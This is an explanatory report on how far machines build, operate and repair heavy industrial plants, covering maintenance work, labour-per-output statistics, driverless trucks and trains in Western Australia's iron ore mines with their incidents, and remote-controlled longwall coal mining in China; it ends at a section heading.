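# Robots and automation in refineries, mines and power plants: what machines can build, operate and repair

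## The work that keeps a heavy industrial plant running

Automation in heavy industry means using machines to build, run, inspect and repair refineries, mines and power plants with less human labour. If everyone left one of these sites, which jobs would machines keep doing, and which would stop? Refineries and power plants belong to the process industry, which makes products from materials that flow continuously through pipes and vessels. Automatic controllers have regulated the temperatures and pressures in those vessels for generations. Yet American mines, refineries and power plants still directly employ about 460,000 people, and many more work there for outside firms.

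How much of this work machines can do matters for forecasts of how soon AI could run industry without human labour, because an AI system that can plan a repair still needs a person or a machine to carry it out. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, an AI researcher, and Lee, a technology journalist, disagree about when AI could maintain the mines and power plants it depends on, and much of their disagreement is about hands-on work.

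### One pump, five kinds of work

To install a pump that moves oil between refinery vessels, for example, a crew pours a concrete base, lifts the pump and its electric motor into place, lines up the two shafts to within a fraction of a millimetre and connects the pipes. Electricians run the cables. The crew does this once, on a site that changes every day, and then leaves.

Operating the pump is the most automated part of the work. A person in a control room chooses how much oil should flow, and a controller moves a valve until the reading on a flow meter matches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* describes refinery operators as running or controlling the processing units, with some specialising in pumping systems or in measuring the oil in storage tanks. Operators also go outside to open valves that have no motor or to take a sample.

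Inspection means finding out what condition the pump is in without changing it. A vibration sensor on its bearing does part of this, and so does a technician who walks past and notices a drip.

When the seal around a pump's shaft starts to leak, operators have to isolate the pump before anyone opens it for repair. They shut the valves on both sides, drain the oil, lock off the motor's power supply and prove that no pressure or voltage remains. A mechanic then takes the pump apart, which is harder if bolts have rusted solid. The mechanic pulls out the old seal, cleans the surfaces, fits a new seal and lines up the shafts again. Engineers call this kind of work "intervention", which covers any physical change to equipment, from turning a valve to replacing a whole pump.

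Periodic overhaul involves the same manual work as repair, but mechanics do it on a schedule. For example, they take apart a pump that still works and replace its parts before they wear out. Equipment that can't be isolated while the plant is running has to wait for a turnaround, a planned shutdown that can bring in thousands of extra workers.

Refineries often install important pumps in pairs, so a plant left without staff could survive some failures. The controller would keep adjusting the valve, and the sensor would keep recording vibration. When the seal failed, the control system might start the second pump, but nothing on site would repair the first. The plant would run until equipment with no working spare failed. Then, if the safety system worked, it would shut the plant down. Nobody deliberately tests this, so how long a given plant would last is a guess.

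### Planned and corrective maintenance

Plants divide maintenance into planned work, such as an overhaul, which they schedule in advance, and corrective work, which they do in response to a fault. The two kinds of work compete for the same people. One historical example is the Statfjord platforms, three oil installations in the Norwegian North Sea. Meland's *Planned maintenance* describes the system there, based on a January 2012 interview with the head of planned maintenance on one of the platforms.

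Every item of equipment had its own maintenance plan. If analysis showed that a pump ran best with an overhaul every three months, a work order was issued at that interval. A team on land worked out the time, people and materials needed for the next fortnight offshore. Managers aimed for 80 per cent planned work and 20 per cent corrective work each fortnight. A breakdown of a key pump took priority over routine jobs. Staff met daily to set deadlines for the faults that technicians reported on their rounds: five days for high-priority jobs, a month for medium ones, six months for low ones and a year for anything non-essential.

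The 80/20 split was a target for dividing up work, not a measure of how often equipment broke. When corrective jobs exceeded 20 per cent, they took people away from planned ones, which presumably led to more breakdowns later. Planned work is not necessarily easy to automate. A known date lets a crew have the right parts and tools ready, and it would help a robot in the same way, but either would still have to reach the equipment. Some of the work sites on Statfjord were cramped and hard to reach, and Meland adds that skilled staff kept old equipment running that the company could otherwise have replaced with more modern units.

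Much of the labour around a repair doesn't involve working on the faulty part. On Statfjord, one contractor, Aker Inspeksjon, X-rayed the pipes and opened them to look for corrosion. Another, Aibel, replaced the bad sections. Kaefer put up the scaffolding, looked after the insulation, did the sandblasting and coating, and hired rope-access teams for places where scaffolding was hard to put up. A machine that could swap a length of pipe would take over only Aibel's part of the job.

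### Automatic, teleoperated and autonomous machines

A machine can do any of these kinds of work with different levels of human help, and people often confuse the terms for those levels.

Automatic control means that a machine holds or changes a measured quantity by a fixed rule, without a person acting each time. A level controller on a tank is a typical case. Suppose the engineers want the tank half full, and the outlet valve normally sits 40 per cent open. The rule might be:

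valve opening = 40% + 2 × (level − 50%)

If the level rises to 55 per cent, the controller opens the valve to 50 per cent, more liquid leaves and the level falls. Real controllers usually add a term for how long the error has lasted, and sometimes one for how fast it is changing, but the rule still covers only one measurement and one valve. If the valve jams, the controller keeps sending the correct signal, but it has no effect.

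Teleoperation means a person controls a machine's every movement from a distance. In some underground mines, a driver sits in a room on the surface and operates a loader by joystick, watching through its cameras. This keeps the driver away from falling rock and saves the trip to the rock face, but operating the loader still takes one driver's full attention.

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out its own actions within a set task and area, with or without human supervision. A driverless haul truck in an open-pit mine sets its own speed, brakes for obstacles and backs up to the loading point, while a controller elsewhere monitors a group of trucks. This can reduce the number of people needed per machine.

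All three words describe how a machine does a particular task, so applying them to a whole site is misleading. A driverless truck may still need a fitter to change its tyres, and a refinery with thousands of automatic controllers may have no machine that can replace a pump seal.

### Human hours per unit of output

The number of robots in a plant is a poor guide to how close it is to running without people. A refinery could buy ten patrol robots and keep every technician, while a cheap float valve, which nobody would count as a robot, can replace a worker who used to watch a tank. In the debate with Lee, Cotra puts the number of humanoid robots in production in the thousands or tens of thousands and grants that they are not very useful yet. Lee argues that a simpler robot can often do 90 per cent of a task, as long as a person sets the box of parts next to it.

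A better measure is the human labour that remains in each ton, barrel or megawatt-hour:

human hours per unit = (operating + inspection + repair + overhaul hours + a share of building hours) ÷ output

The hours should include everyone who works on the plant, whoever employs them. Construction hours are spread over everything the plant will produce in its lifetime. If a plant took 2 million person-hours to build and will make 100 million barrels, construction adds 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, to each barrel. Replacing ten drivers with ten robot technicians adds robots without changing the hours of work per barrel.

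Statistics agencies publish roughly the inverse of this measure, output per hour. Coal shows how it can mislead. According to the National Mining Association's *Most Requested Coal Statistics 2024* (2025), American miners produced 6.71 short tons per hour in 2021 and 5.22 in 2024, so the labour needed per ton rose from about 9 minutes to 11 and a half. *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026), from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, reports that coal output fell from 565 million to 525 million tons over the same years, while the number of miners, including contractors, rose from 60,714 to 68,462. The rise in labour per ton is therefore not good evidence that the machines got worse.

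Output per worker can depend more on geology than on machinery. Longwall mining uses a machine that shears coal off a long face beneath moving roof supports. It yielded 12.66 tons per employee hour in Montana and 2.38 in Alabama in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2024*. Comparing much the same group of mines over time is safer than comparing states. Figures from the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection for the state's underground coal mines work out at 11.4 minutes of labour per ton in 2024 and 10.3 in 2025. Output rose by 3.5 per cent while the workforce shrank by 234 people, to 2,865.

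Across American mining as a whole, by contrast, output per hour fell every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mining (except Oil and Gas)*. The total fall was 14 per cent, so a unit of output took about 16 per cent more labour than in 2021. In refining, the Bureau's *Petroleum and Coal Products Manufacturing* shows output per hour rising by 3.3 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, slipping in 2024 and falling by 3.3 per cent in 2025, which left it roughly 2 per cent above its 2021 level. These figures do not show that automation was already emptying American mines and refineries of workers by 2025, although poorer ore or idle capacity could explain some of the declines, and an average can hide one highly automated site.

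### Who does the work in the United States

Mining, excluding oil and gas, had 189,600 jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. (With oil and gas, the total is 565,900, according to the Bureau's *Mining, Quarrying, and Oil and Gas Extraction*.) About a third of the 189,600 operate equipment or drive trucks. In 2025 the industry employed 20,900 people on excavators, loaders and draglines, 18,530 on other construction equipment, 12,810 as heavy-truck drivers and 12,560 on continuous miners, machines that cut into the seam with a rotating drum. Mine workers also work long weeks. The Bureau's *Hours Worked for Mining* (2026) gives a total of 438.5 million hours for 2025, or about 219,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each.

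Refining, together with smaller businesses such as asphalt and lubricant makers, had 109,500 jobs in July 2026. Only 18,720 of the industry's workers in 2025 were in the Bureau of Labor Statistics group that covers refinery operators, pump system operators and gaugers. The most detailed split for the repair trades is from May 2023, when the bureau counted 8,640 people in installation, maintenance and repair, fewer than the industry's 9,270 managers. It lists electricians, pipefitters and boilermakers separately, under construction. The industry had 1,250 electricians, 710 pipefitters and 110 boilermakers, who build and mend boilers and pressure vessels. That is too few people to maintain the pipes and vessels of a national refining industry, and outside firms supply the rest.

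Private power plants employed 161,100 people in December 2025, down from 197,500 in January 2000, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that excludes power lines and substations. Employment was lowest in August 2021, at 140,300. Plants that burn fossil fuels have stayed at around 75,000 jobs since 2021, and the growth has come from nuclear, solar, wind and other sources. Nuclear sites are the most labour-intensive, with an average of 192 jobs each. Official figures for the trades are easier to find for utilities as a whole, which also supply gas and water and had 608,100 jobs in July 2026. In 2025, utilities employed 22,280 people to install and repair valves and controls and 65,310 to work on power lines, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities*.

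The main weakness of all these totals is that they sort jobs by the employer's industry. A pipefitter who spends the year moving between refinery shutdowns usually works for a construction or maintenance company, so the statistics count the job in that company's industry. The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) tries to correct for this by surveying employers in other industries about their energy work. For 2025 it counted 192,000 workers in utility power generation and 294,000 construction workers building and installing new generating equipment. The second figure includes people who install solar panels on houses, whom the standard statistics usually class with electrical contractors, so it overstates the number who build power plants. Totals for the utilities sector also miss some operators, since only 69 per cent of power plant operators work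 in that sector, according to *Browse by Industry* in the occupational database O*NET OnLine.

Mining has the best count of contractors because its safety regulator includes them. The Mine Safety and Health Administration recorded 327,465 miners in 2025, about 138,000 more than the 189,600 jobs in the mining statistics, but the two agencies define the industry differently, so contractors may not explain the whole gap. In the West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety and Training's *2024 Summary Update*, independent contractors made up 35,974 of the 49,649 people reported at the state's mines at the end of 2021, though some may have spent only a few days at a mine. Hours worked would show how much of the labor contractors do, but the National Mining Association's coal figures exclude contractors from tons per hour. A mine that outsourced its repairs would therefore show a gain on that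 measure even if the number of people on site stayed the same.

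## Driverless trucks and trains in Western Australia's iron ore mines

Machines have taken over driving more completely than any other mining job, and few places have automated it more than the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia where Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue dig iron ore from open pits. Day and night, haul trucks there carry up to 300 tonnes of rock each from an excavator to a crusher or waste dump, then return empty for the next load. The first commercial fleets of driverless haul trucks started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for an American workplace safety agency. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that by August 2026 more than 90 per cent of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks were driverless.

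### From the excavator to the crusher

A driverless truck follows a map of the haul roads. Staff survey the roads and enter the lanes, junctions, tipping points and speed limits into the control system, and they keep updating the map as digging changes the shape of the pit. A satellite receiver locates the truck accurately enough to keep it in its lane. The control system assigns the truck an excavator and then a place to tip, and the truck steers, brakes and reverses along the route by itself.

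The system clears each truck to use a stretch of road ahead. Touch screens in nearby crewed vehicles show this stretch as a "permission line", so a driver can tell that a truck on a side road is about to turn. Before a crewed vehicle enters the gated autonomous zone, its driver logs on to the system, and a controller confirms by radio that the vehicle is visible on the map. The software then draws a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and trucks that come too close to the bubble slow down or stop. A vehicle without the equipment can enter only with an escort that has it.

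The trucks carry radar and lasers, front and rear, to detect objects that are not on the map and have no bubble, such as a rock that has fallen off the truck in front. If an object is in the way, the sensors trigger the brakes, but they can't identify it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a study of BHP's Jimblebar mine, where the trucks could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider or an unregistered vehicle. A truck also stops if it loses its radio link, and people in the zone can stop the system with a red emergency button in their vehicle.

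Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres south of the mines. They deal with stopped trucks, answer requests to enter the zone and lower speed limits when someone in the pit reports a wet road.

Driverless trucks have succeeded in mines partly because the site makes their job easier. A mining company decides who comes through the gate, puts a transmitter on every vehicle and can rebuild a junction that causes trouble. The trucks repeat a small number of routes thousands of times. Public roads offer almost none of this help. Stopping is also nearly always safe in a mine and loses only some production, whereas a taxi that braked hard for tumbleweed would endanger the cars behind it. A driverless mining truck can therefore work with a much cruder understanding of its surroundings than a driverless taxi needs.

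### Greater Nammuldi and the growth of the fleets

The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a visit to Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto mine complex, in 2024, before most of the recent growth in truck numbers. The complex had more than 50 driverless trucks and a handful of manual ones, which worked in a separate area. About 400 people were on site at any one time, all flown in for stints of several days. The control centre in Perth had about one controller for every 25 trucks. Rough road surfaces stopped a couple of the trucks during the visit.

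Matthew Holcz, who ran Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, estimated that automation had raised productivity by about 15 per cent, though this is the company's estimate of the return on its own investment. Driverless trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes, and they can go faster when fewer crewed vehicles are around. The OECD's *How can automation contribute to energy efficiency and reduced environmental impact* (2018) reports that in 2016 each driverless truck worked about 1,000 hours more than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling cost 15 per cent less. These figures probably also come from Rio Tinto.

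GlobalData, a market research company, counts autonomous haul trucks each July. The trade publication Mining Technology gives the counts for 2024 and 2025, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives the latest.

| | World | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
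| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

China accounted for 87 per cent of the growth in the global driverless truck fleet in the first year and 95 per cent in the second. Outside China, the fleet grew by 15 per cent and then by only 6 per cent. Australia had 1,024 driverless trucks in July 2025, up from 927. Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, but the global fleet passed that number more than four years early.

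The counts include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver, and some of the Chinese increase may be trucks that GlobalData had missed before. The leading Chinese makers also tend to build much smaller trucks than the ones in the Pilbara, so each one carries less. Most of the world's haul trucks still have drivers. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* gives an undated estimate that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled machines make up 4.2 per cent of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders.

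Mines can convert their existing trucks to run without drivers instead of waiting to replace them. In late 2025, the Roy Hill mine in the Pilbara finished converting all 78 of its trucks, which came from two manufacturers. By November 2026 the trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

### Two hundred drivers and eight controllers

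Suppose a mine runs 50 trucks around the clock and employs four drivers for each, or 200 drivers in total. If one controller can supervise 25 trucks, the mine needs two controllers on each of four crews, or eight controllers. Automation would then remove a net 192 jobs.

The figure of four drivers depends on the roster. With 12-hour shifts, a truck needs two drivers a day, so:

drivers per truck = 2 ÷ share of days each driver works

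The most common roster for Australia's fly-in workers is two weeks on and one week off, according to Thomas, in *Automation and FIFO*. On that roster each driver works two-thirds of the days, so a truck needs three drivers. If drivers have as much time off as on, a truck needs four. Holidays and illness raise the number, while time trucks spend in the workshop lowers it. Four drivers per truck is therefore a reasonable estimate, but towards the high end. With three per truck, the mine would have 150 drivers to replace.

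Rio Tinto's planned cuts allow another rough check on the number of jobs lost per truck. According to the OECD, the company had almost 400 trucks in the Pilbara, planned to make about 30 per cent of them driverless and expected to cut 500 jobs. That is about four jobs per truck if the cuts relate only to the 120 or so driverless trucks, or just over one if they relate to the whole fleet.

Eight controllers is probably too few. One controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked after 25 trucks "with one builder", a second person who keeps the digital map up to date. Adding a builder for each controller raises the control room from eight posts to 16. The workload may still be unsustainable. An experienced trainer told the researchers that burn-out among controllers is "a big thing", and in another study they cite, controllers went six hours without a break because nobody could relieve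 them. But even if the mine doubled the control room again, to 32 posts, it would employ 168 fewer people to move the same amount of rock.

However, driving was never most of the work. At Greater Nammuldi, drivers for fifty trucks on two shifts would add 100 people to the site. If the BBC's figure of 400 people covers both shifts, driverless trucks have cut the number on site by about a fifth.

### Posts cut and people dismissed

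Accounts of Rio Tinto's job losses from automation differ, perhaps because a company can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. The OECD reports that automating trucks at two of the company's 16 Pilbara mines cut about 200 jobs, and that the 500 cuts expected across all 16 equalled about 4 per cent of its workforce in the region. Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost their job because of automation. It said some drivers had become controllers, some had learned to operate excavators or bulldozers, and others had moved to manual trucks at other mines.

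Expansion made it easier to automate without layoffs. Thomas puts the number of fly-in mining workers in the Pilbara at 13,384 in 2023, 400 per cent more than in 2011, so the industry was hiring while it automated its trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that companies generally reported no redundancies. Retraining didn't suit everyone, though. One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs with its new driverless system and accepted 80.

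Moving drivers to manual trucks stops working once few manual trucks are left. Shane Roulstone, who coordinates an alliance representing Pilbara mine workers, told the BBC that he expected job losses eventually: "It is just the mathematics of it." In August 2026 BHP told staff at its Mining Area C operation that it would make some roles redundant as driverless trucks moved into the last part of the mine. Rauso's *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine* quotes industry sources who put the cuts at up to about 10 per cent of the 1,596 people there. That would be about 160 jobs, equivalent to the drivers of 40 trucks at four drivers per truck. BHP said it would give priority to finding other roles in the company for affected staff, and the estimate doesn't allow for people who get them.

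Two months later, BHP announced about 300 more job cuts across its Western Australian iron ore business. MiningMX's *BHP to cut 300 iron ore jobs in Australia as costs mount* (2026) attributes the cuts to falling commodity prices and higher fuel and shipping costs, so they are weak evidence about automation's effect on jobs.

These cuts are much smaller than some forecasts. The OECD cites a 2016 estimate that fully autonomous equipment could reduce the workforce of an open-pit iron ore mine by 30 to 40 per cent, and mentions other estimates as high as 75 per cent. Driverless trucks alone can't produce cuts that large, because too many people at a mine do other work.

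### The people who remain

People still operate the excavators that load the trucks. Researchers have been trying to automate excavators since at least 1999, but in 2023 Haight and Burgess-Limerick found only systems that assist the operator, and they saw no sign of a driverless excavator coming soon. Komatsu and Caterpillar were working on one by the time of the BBC's visit. Mines have less incentive to automate excavators than trucks because each excavator loads several trucks, so there are fewer operators to replace, and an excavator that stopped for tumbleweed would delay all the trucks waiting for it. Operating an excavator has also become more tiring, because driverless trucks keep arriving without a break.

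Automation has spread from the trucks to blast-hole drills, which bore the holes for explosives. Australia had 166 autonomous drills in June 2026, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), and Chile, in second place, had 58. One operator can supervise several drills; Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a workstation that controls three. One mine reported drilling 37 per cent faster. In 2021 engineers were still developing trucks that could load the explosives into the holes automatically.

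Bulldozers are only partly automated. At a coal mine in Queensland, one operator supervises up to four from a distance. The operator makes the first push by remote control, and the dozer then repeats it up to 12 times before the operator has to reconnect. This repetition suits removing the rock and soil above a coal seam, where the machines push along straight parallel slots. A dozer in an iron ore pit spends much of its time clearing spilled rock around an excavator, which is less regular work.

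Graders and water carts work constantly to keep the roads smooth and the dust down. Rio Tinto was testing a driverless water cart, nicknamed Henry, at Greater Nammuldi in 2024. Komatsu is also developing autonomous water trucks, according to Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026). Driverless trucks may have added to this work. A water cart operator told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the roads became rougher when the trucks arrived, and suggested that the trucks vary their path to avoid wearing "tram tracks" into the surface.

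Some jobs that drivers used to do still need a person. Somebody else now refuels the truck, and has to be sure it is in a mode that stops it driving off. Tyre crews use a loader with a gripping arm to lift wheels weighing several tonnes. One person drives the loader while another works on the wheel nuts.

The largest obstacle to a mine without people is the maintenance done by fitters and electricians. Evans notes that haulage was comparatively easy to automate because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment, whereas maintenance is much less predictable. A burst hydraulic hose can be anywhere on the machine, behind other parts and under mud. Software can help by predicting which component will fail. The OECD cites an estimate that automation could cut maintenance costs by up to 8 per cent, partly because the trucks make fewer stops and manoeuvres. But a driverless truck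 also works more hours a year and carries more equipment that can break. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that mines needed more specialists in sensors, electrical systems and software after they automated.

Companies still train people for the older trades too. BHP has spent around A$300 million on two training centres where apprentices learn to be diesel mechanics, fitters and boilermakers, but in 2026 it made up to two dozen staff redundant at one of them. The Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, an Australian training body, projects that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10 per cent by 2028, as will the number of welders and flame cutters.

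The processing plant already runs largely under automatic control, and Rio Tinto's staff in Perth operate parts of it remotely. At the company's Gudai-Darri mine, robots have worked in the ore-sampling laboratory since 2022. People repair the crushers, screens and conveyors by hand, much of the time during planned shutdowns. Thomas lists this work among the jobs that people will keep for some time.

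When crews replace the liners in a grinding mill, a machine does the heavy part of the work but does not replace the crew. Most Pilbara ore needs only crushing and screening, but some iron ore, and most copper and gold ore, goes through a mill, a rotating drum that grinds rock to powder. Steel or rubber liners protect the inside of the drum, and crews replace them when they wear out. They stop and isolate the mill, knock out the old bolts, and use a relining machine, a large arm that reaches into the drum, to hold each new liner in place. Usually one worker drives the arm with hand controls while others guide the liner and fasten the bolts.

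### Wet roads and misplaced trust

On the companies' own figures, driverless trucks have fewer accidents than trucks with drivers, and no driver is in the cab to be hurt when one crashes. At Jimblebar, truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, as BHP automated the fleet. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that most of Rio's autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the others in more than automation, but such differences probably don't account for all of a tenfold gap.

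The accidents that still happen are of a kind that drivers used to help prevent. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed the Western Australian regulator's summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 53 incidents involving driverless trucks and eight involving drills. The most common kind, with 18 cases, was a crewed vehicle crossing a driverless truck's permission line. Seven of these ended in a collision. At Jimblebar in 2014, a driverless truck turned into the path of a water cart at about 40 kilometres an hour and couldn't stop in time. It was following a turning loop that was on the control system's map but that nobody had marked on the ground.

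Ten trucks lost their grip on wet roads. A driverless truck can't detect that a road is wet, so it depends on traction control and on a person to set a lower speed limit, whereas a driver can see rain, slow down and warn others by radio. In July 2017, one truck was going down a ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels slid. It left its lane, braked hard and stopped against the roadside earth bank. Somebody had put too much water on the ramp, and engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Leonida's *Optimizing Autonomous Haulage* describes a collision between two driverless trucks after heavy rain at Jimblebar in March 2019. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say nobody knows whether driverless trucks slide more often than driven ones, but they think an alert, experienced driver would probably have noticed the danger.

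The trucks' reliability creates a hazard because people start to count on it. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked to avoid it, and the driver neither stopped nor reported it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably saw the truck and trusted it to stop, and they add that the same behaviour could kill someone on a wet road.

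Recovering a stopped driverless truck can be more dangerous than working near a moving one. In December 2019 a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped, as they are designed to when they lose contact. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two operators went to collect them. Staff had switched off the light vehicles' connection to the system, which removed the vehicles' protective bubbles from its map. With no obstacle left on the map, both trucks returned to autonomous mode and drove forward as the operators were trying to board. One operator had already reached the cab and applied the brake, and the other stepped clear. The trucks' sensors had not detected either operator.

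A person supervising several machines at once can miss a problem with one while attending to another. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, a trainee overseeing three semi-autonomous dozers was looking into a fault on one of them when another dozer reversed into an excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

### The driverless trains

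Rio Tinto's ore leaves the mines on driverless trains about 2.4 kilometres long. Staff in Perth set the route, and computers on board and in the control centre then run the train to the port, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Unlike the trucks, the trains encounter the public, at 42 level crossings, but they need no steering and signals keep other trains out of their way. The company kept enough drivers for shunting and recovering broken-down trains.

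One such recovery went wrong in May 2024. The fullest account is the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). On the evening of 12 May, a driverless train with 240 loaded wagons pulled apart going over a hill. Drivers took the front part away, leaving 222 wagons on the track. Six workers were at the northern end of these wagons, preparing to attach a relief locomotive, when a mayday call came over the radio shortly after midnight. Two were on the train and got off. At about 12:23 a.m., another loaded driverless train ran into the southern end.

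The union believes that controllers sent an "on-site override" to the wrong train, one that had no driver. The command lets a recovery locomotive approach a disabled train, on the assumption that a driver aboard will stop it in time. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto suspended the procedure after the collision but said it was confident that its signalling, driverless system and operating procedures were safe.

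The company also said that nobody had been nearby. The wagons would have stretched for about 2.2 kilometres, so the crew may have been that far from the impact, although the shock of a collision can travel along a whole train. The rail safety regulator first gave yet another account, in *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia*, in which a recovery train had reportedly hit the driverless train it was going to fetch.

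No investigator's report that could establish the cause of the collision appears to be public. Mining Monthly's *May 13 robot train derailment still under investigation* reports that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau did not take up the case and left it to the rail regulator, ONRSR. As of July 2026, ONRSR's list of prosecutions included no case over the collision. The explanation that a controller sent the override to the wrong train therefore rests on the union's account and on Rio Tinto's decision to stop using the override.

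## Remote-controlled machines in underground mines

Companies have a stronger reason to move people away from machines underground than in an open pit, because roofs fall and coal seams give off methane, which can explode. China Energy News (2026) reports that China mined 4.85 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, with 0.045 deaths per million tonnes, which works out at about 220 deaths. Operating machines remotely is also harder underground. A driverless truck in the Pilbara finds its position by satellite, but satellite signals don't reach underground coal seams. Methane also makes much of a coal mine an explosive atmosphere zone, where only certified equipment may run.

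### One pass along the coal face

At the Jinjie mine in Shaanxi province, miners ride an explosion-proof diesel vehicle for about 40 minutes to reach the longwall face. The face is a wall of coal 444 metres long and, on average, 3.2 metres high. When someone presses the start button, a shearer, a machine with a large rotating drum at each end, travels along the wall and cuts off a strip 0.865 metres deep. If a cubic metre of coal weighs 1.3 tonnes, one pass yields:

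444 × 3.2 × 0.865 × 1.3 ≈ 1,600 tonnes

The block of coal is 1,541 metres long, so the shearer needs nearly 1,800 passes to mine it all.

The coal drops onto an armoured conveyor that runs the length of the face and also serves as the shearer's track. A row of hydraulic roof supports, about 200 on a typical face according to Encyclopedia.pub, stands behind the conveyor. After the shearer passes, hydraulic rams push the conveyor against the fresh coal. Each support then lowers slightly, moves forward and presses against the roof again, and the roof behind it collapses. On an automated face, the supports do this in sequence as the shearer goes by.

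Turning round at the end of the face is more awkward, because the shearer has to cut a wedge of coal to enter the next strip. A longer face needs fewer turns per tonne, which is one advantage of the unusually long face at Jinjie.

### Finding the shearer without satellites

The shearer carries an inertial navigation system, in which gyroscopes measure how the machine turns and accelerometers measure changes in its speed. A computer adds up these measurements to calculate the position, so any errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position is 180 metres out after ten minutes.

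Running on a track helps, because counting the turns of the drive wheel gives the distance travelled along the face. The gyroscopes then only have to supply the direction, and for each short step the computer calculates:

sideways shift = distance travelled × sine of the heading angle

Adding these shifts together gives the shape of the conveyor. Where it bows, the rams can straighten it on the next pass by pushing it a longer or shorter distance.

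Small errors in direction still matter. The Xinjiang Department of Emergency Management's draft notice on keeping automated mines in daily use, *关于进一步加强煤矿智能化建设和推进智能化煤矿常态化运行的通知* (2025), asks for accuracy within 100 millimetres. On a face as long as Jinjie's, a constant heading error of 0.013 degrees would be enough to reach that limit. According to Encyclopedia.pub, research teams in Australia and China therefore measure how far the face has retreated and how far the equipment has crept sideways, and also recalibrate the recorded path backwards.

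The shearer's position doesn't show where the coal ends and the rock begins. Many faces rely on memory cutting, in which an operator steers the drums through one pass, the computer records their height at each point, and the shearer repeats the pattern. If the seam rises, dips or gets thinner, the drums cut into rock or leave coal behind until an operator watching on video adjusts them. Operators also step in when a support fails to move properly. The Xinjiang notice sets a target of using memory cutting or automatic adjustment at least 80 per cent of the time, so a mine can meet it while people steer a fifth of the cutting.

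Operators may work on the surface or underground. China's first coal face with remote control from the surface opened at Huangling in 2014, according to *Ten-year development and practice of coal mine intelligentization technology in China* (2025). But the national guidelines, *煤矿智能化建设指南* (2021), put the full set of remote controls in a centre in a tunnel near the face. They require the surface centre only to monitor the equipment and to start and stop it. The Daliuta mine exceeds this requirement with a surface cabin from which an operator can direct the shearer and supports.

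### Crew and output at Caojiatan

Caojiatan, another mine in Shaanxi, produces 25 million tonnes a year with fewer than 1,100 employees. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the mine uses 5.3 minutes of labour per tonne (4.8 per short ton), less than half as much as Pennsylvania's underground coal mines used in 2025. The employee count may leave out contractors, and the miners may work more than 2,000 hours a year, so the gap could be smaller.

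A conventional face needs more than ten operators per shift, according to China Energy News, but Caojiatan's needs only a few. Li Zenglin, the mine's chairman, said that fewer than 200 people go underground on a production shift, compared with at least 500 or 600 at a conventional mine of the same capacity.

The automated face accounts for only a small part of that difference, perhaps ten people out of 300 or more. Conveyor belts account for some of the rest. A 10-kilometre belt used to need 20 to 30 people to patrol and repair it, and Caojiatan now has three to five people on the surface watching through cameras and robots.

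Geology probably explains much of the remainder. Caojiatan's main seam is about 10 metres thick, shallow and nearly flat, with very little gas. For faces of equal length, each metre of advance yields three times as much coal as at Jinjie, so the mine needs fewer tunnels and fewer people to dig them. Miners used to mine such thick seams in layers, or let the upper coal fall behind the supports and lose about 15 per cent of it. Caojiatan and its partners built supports tall enough to mine all 10 metres in one pass, up from a previous limit in China of 8.8 metres. Some of the mine's high output per worker therefore comes from bigger machines rather than more autonomous ones.

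Thin seams hold less coal than thicker ones, but there is more reason to remove the operator because they would have to crawl. Science and Technology Daily's *Intelligent Mining of Super Thin Coal Seams* (2026) describes a cutting machine that engineers reduced in height from 630 to 588 millimetres, partly by raising the voltage to fit a smaller motor. They began testing it in a mine in October 2022, and monthly output rose from 15,000–20,000 tonnes to 40,000–50,000 tonnes.

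### What China counts as an intelligent mine

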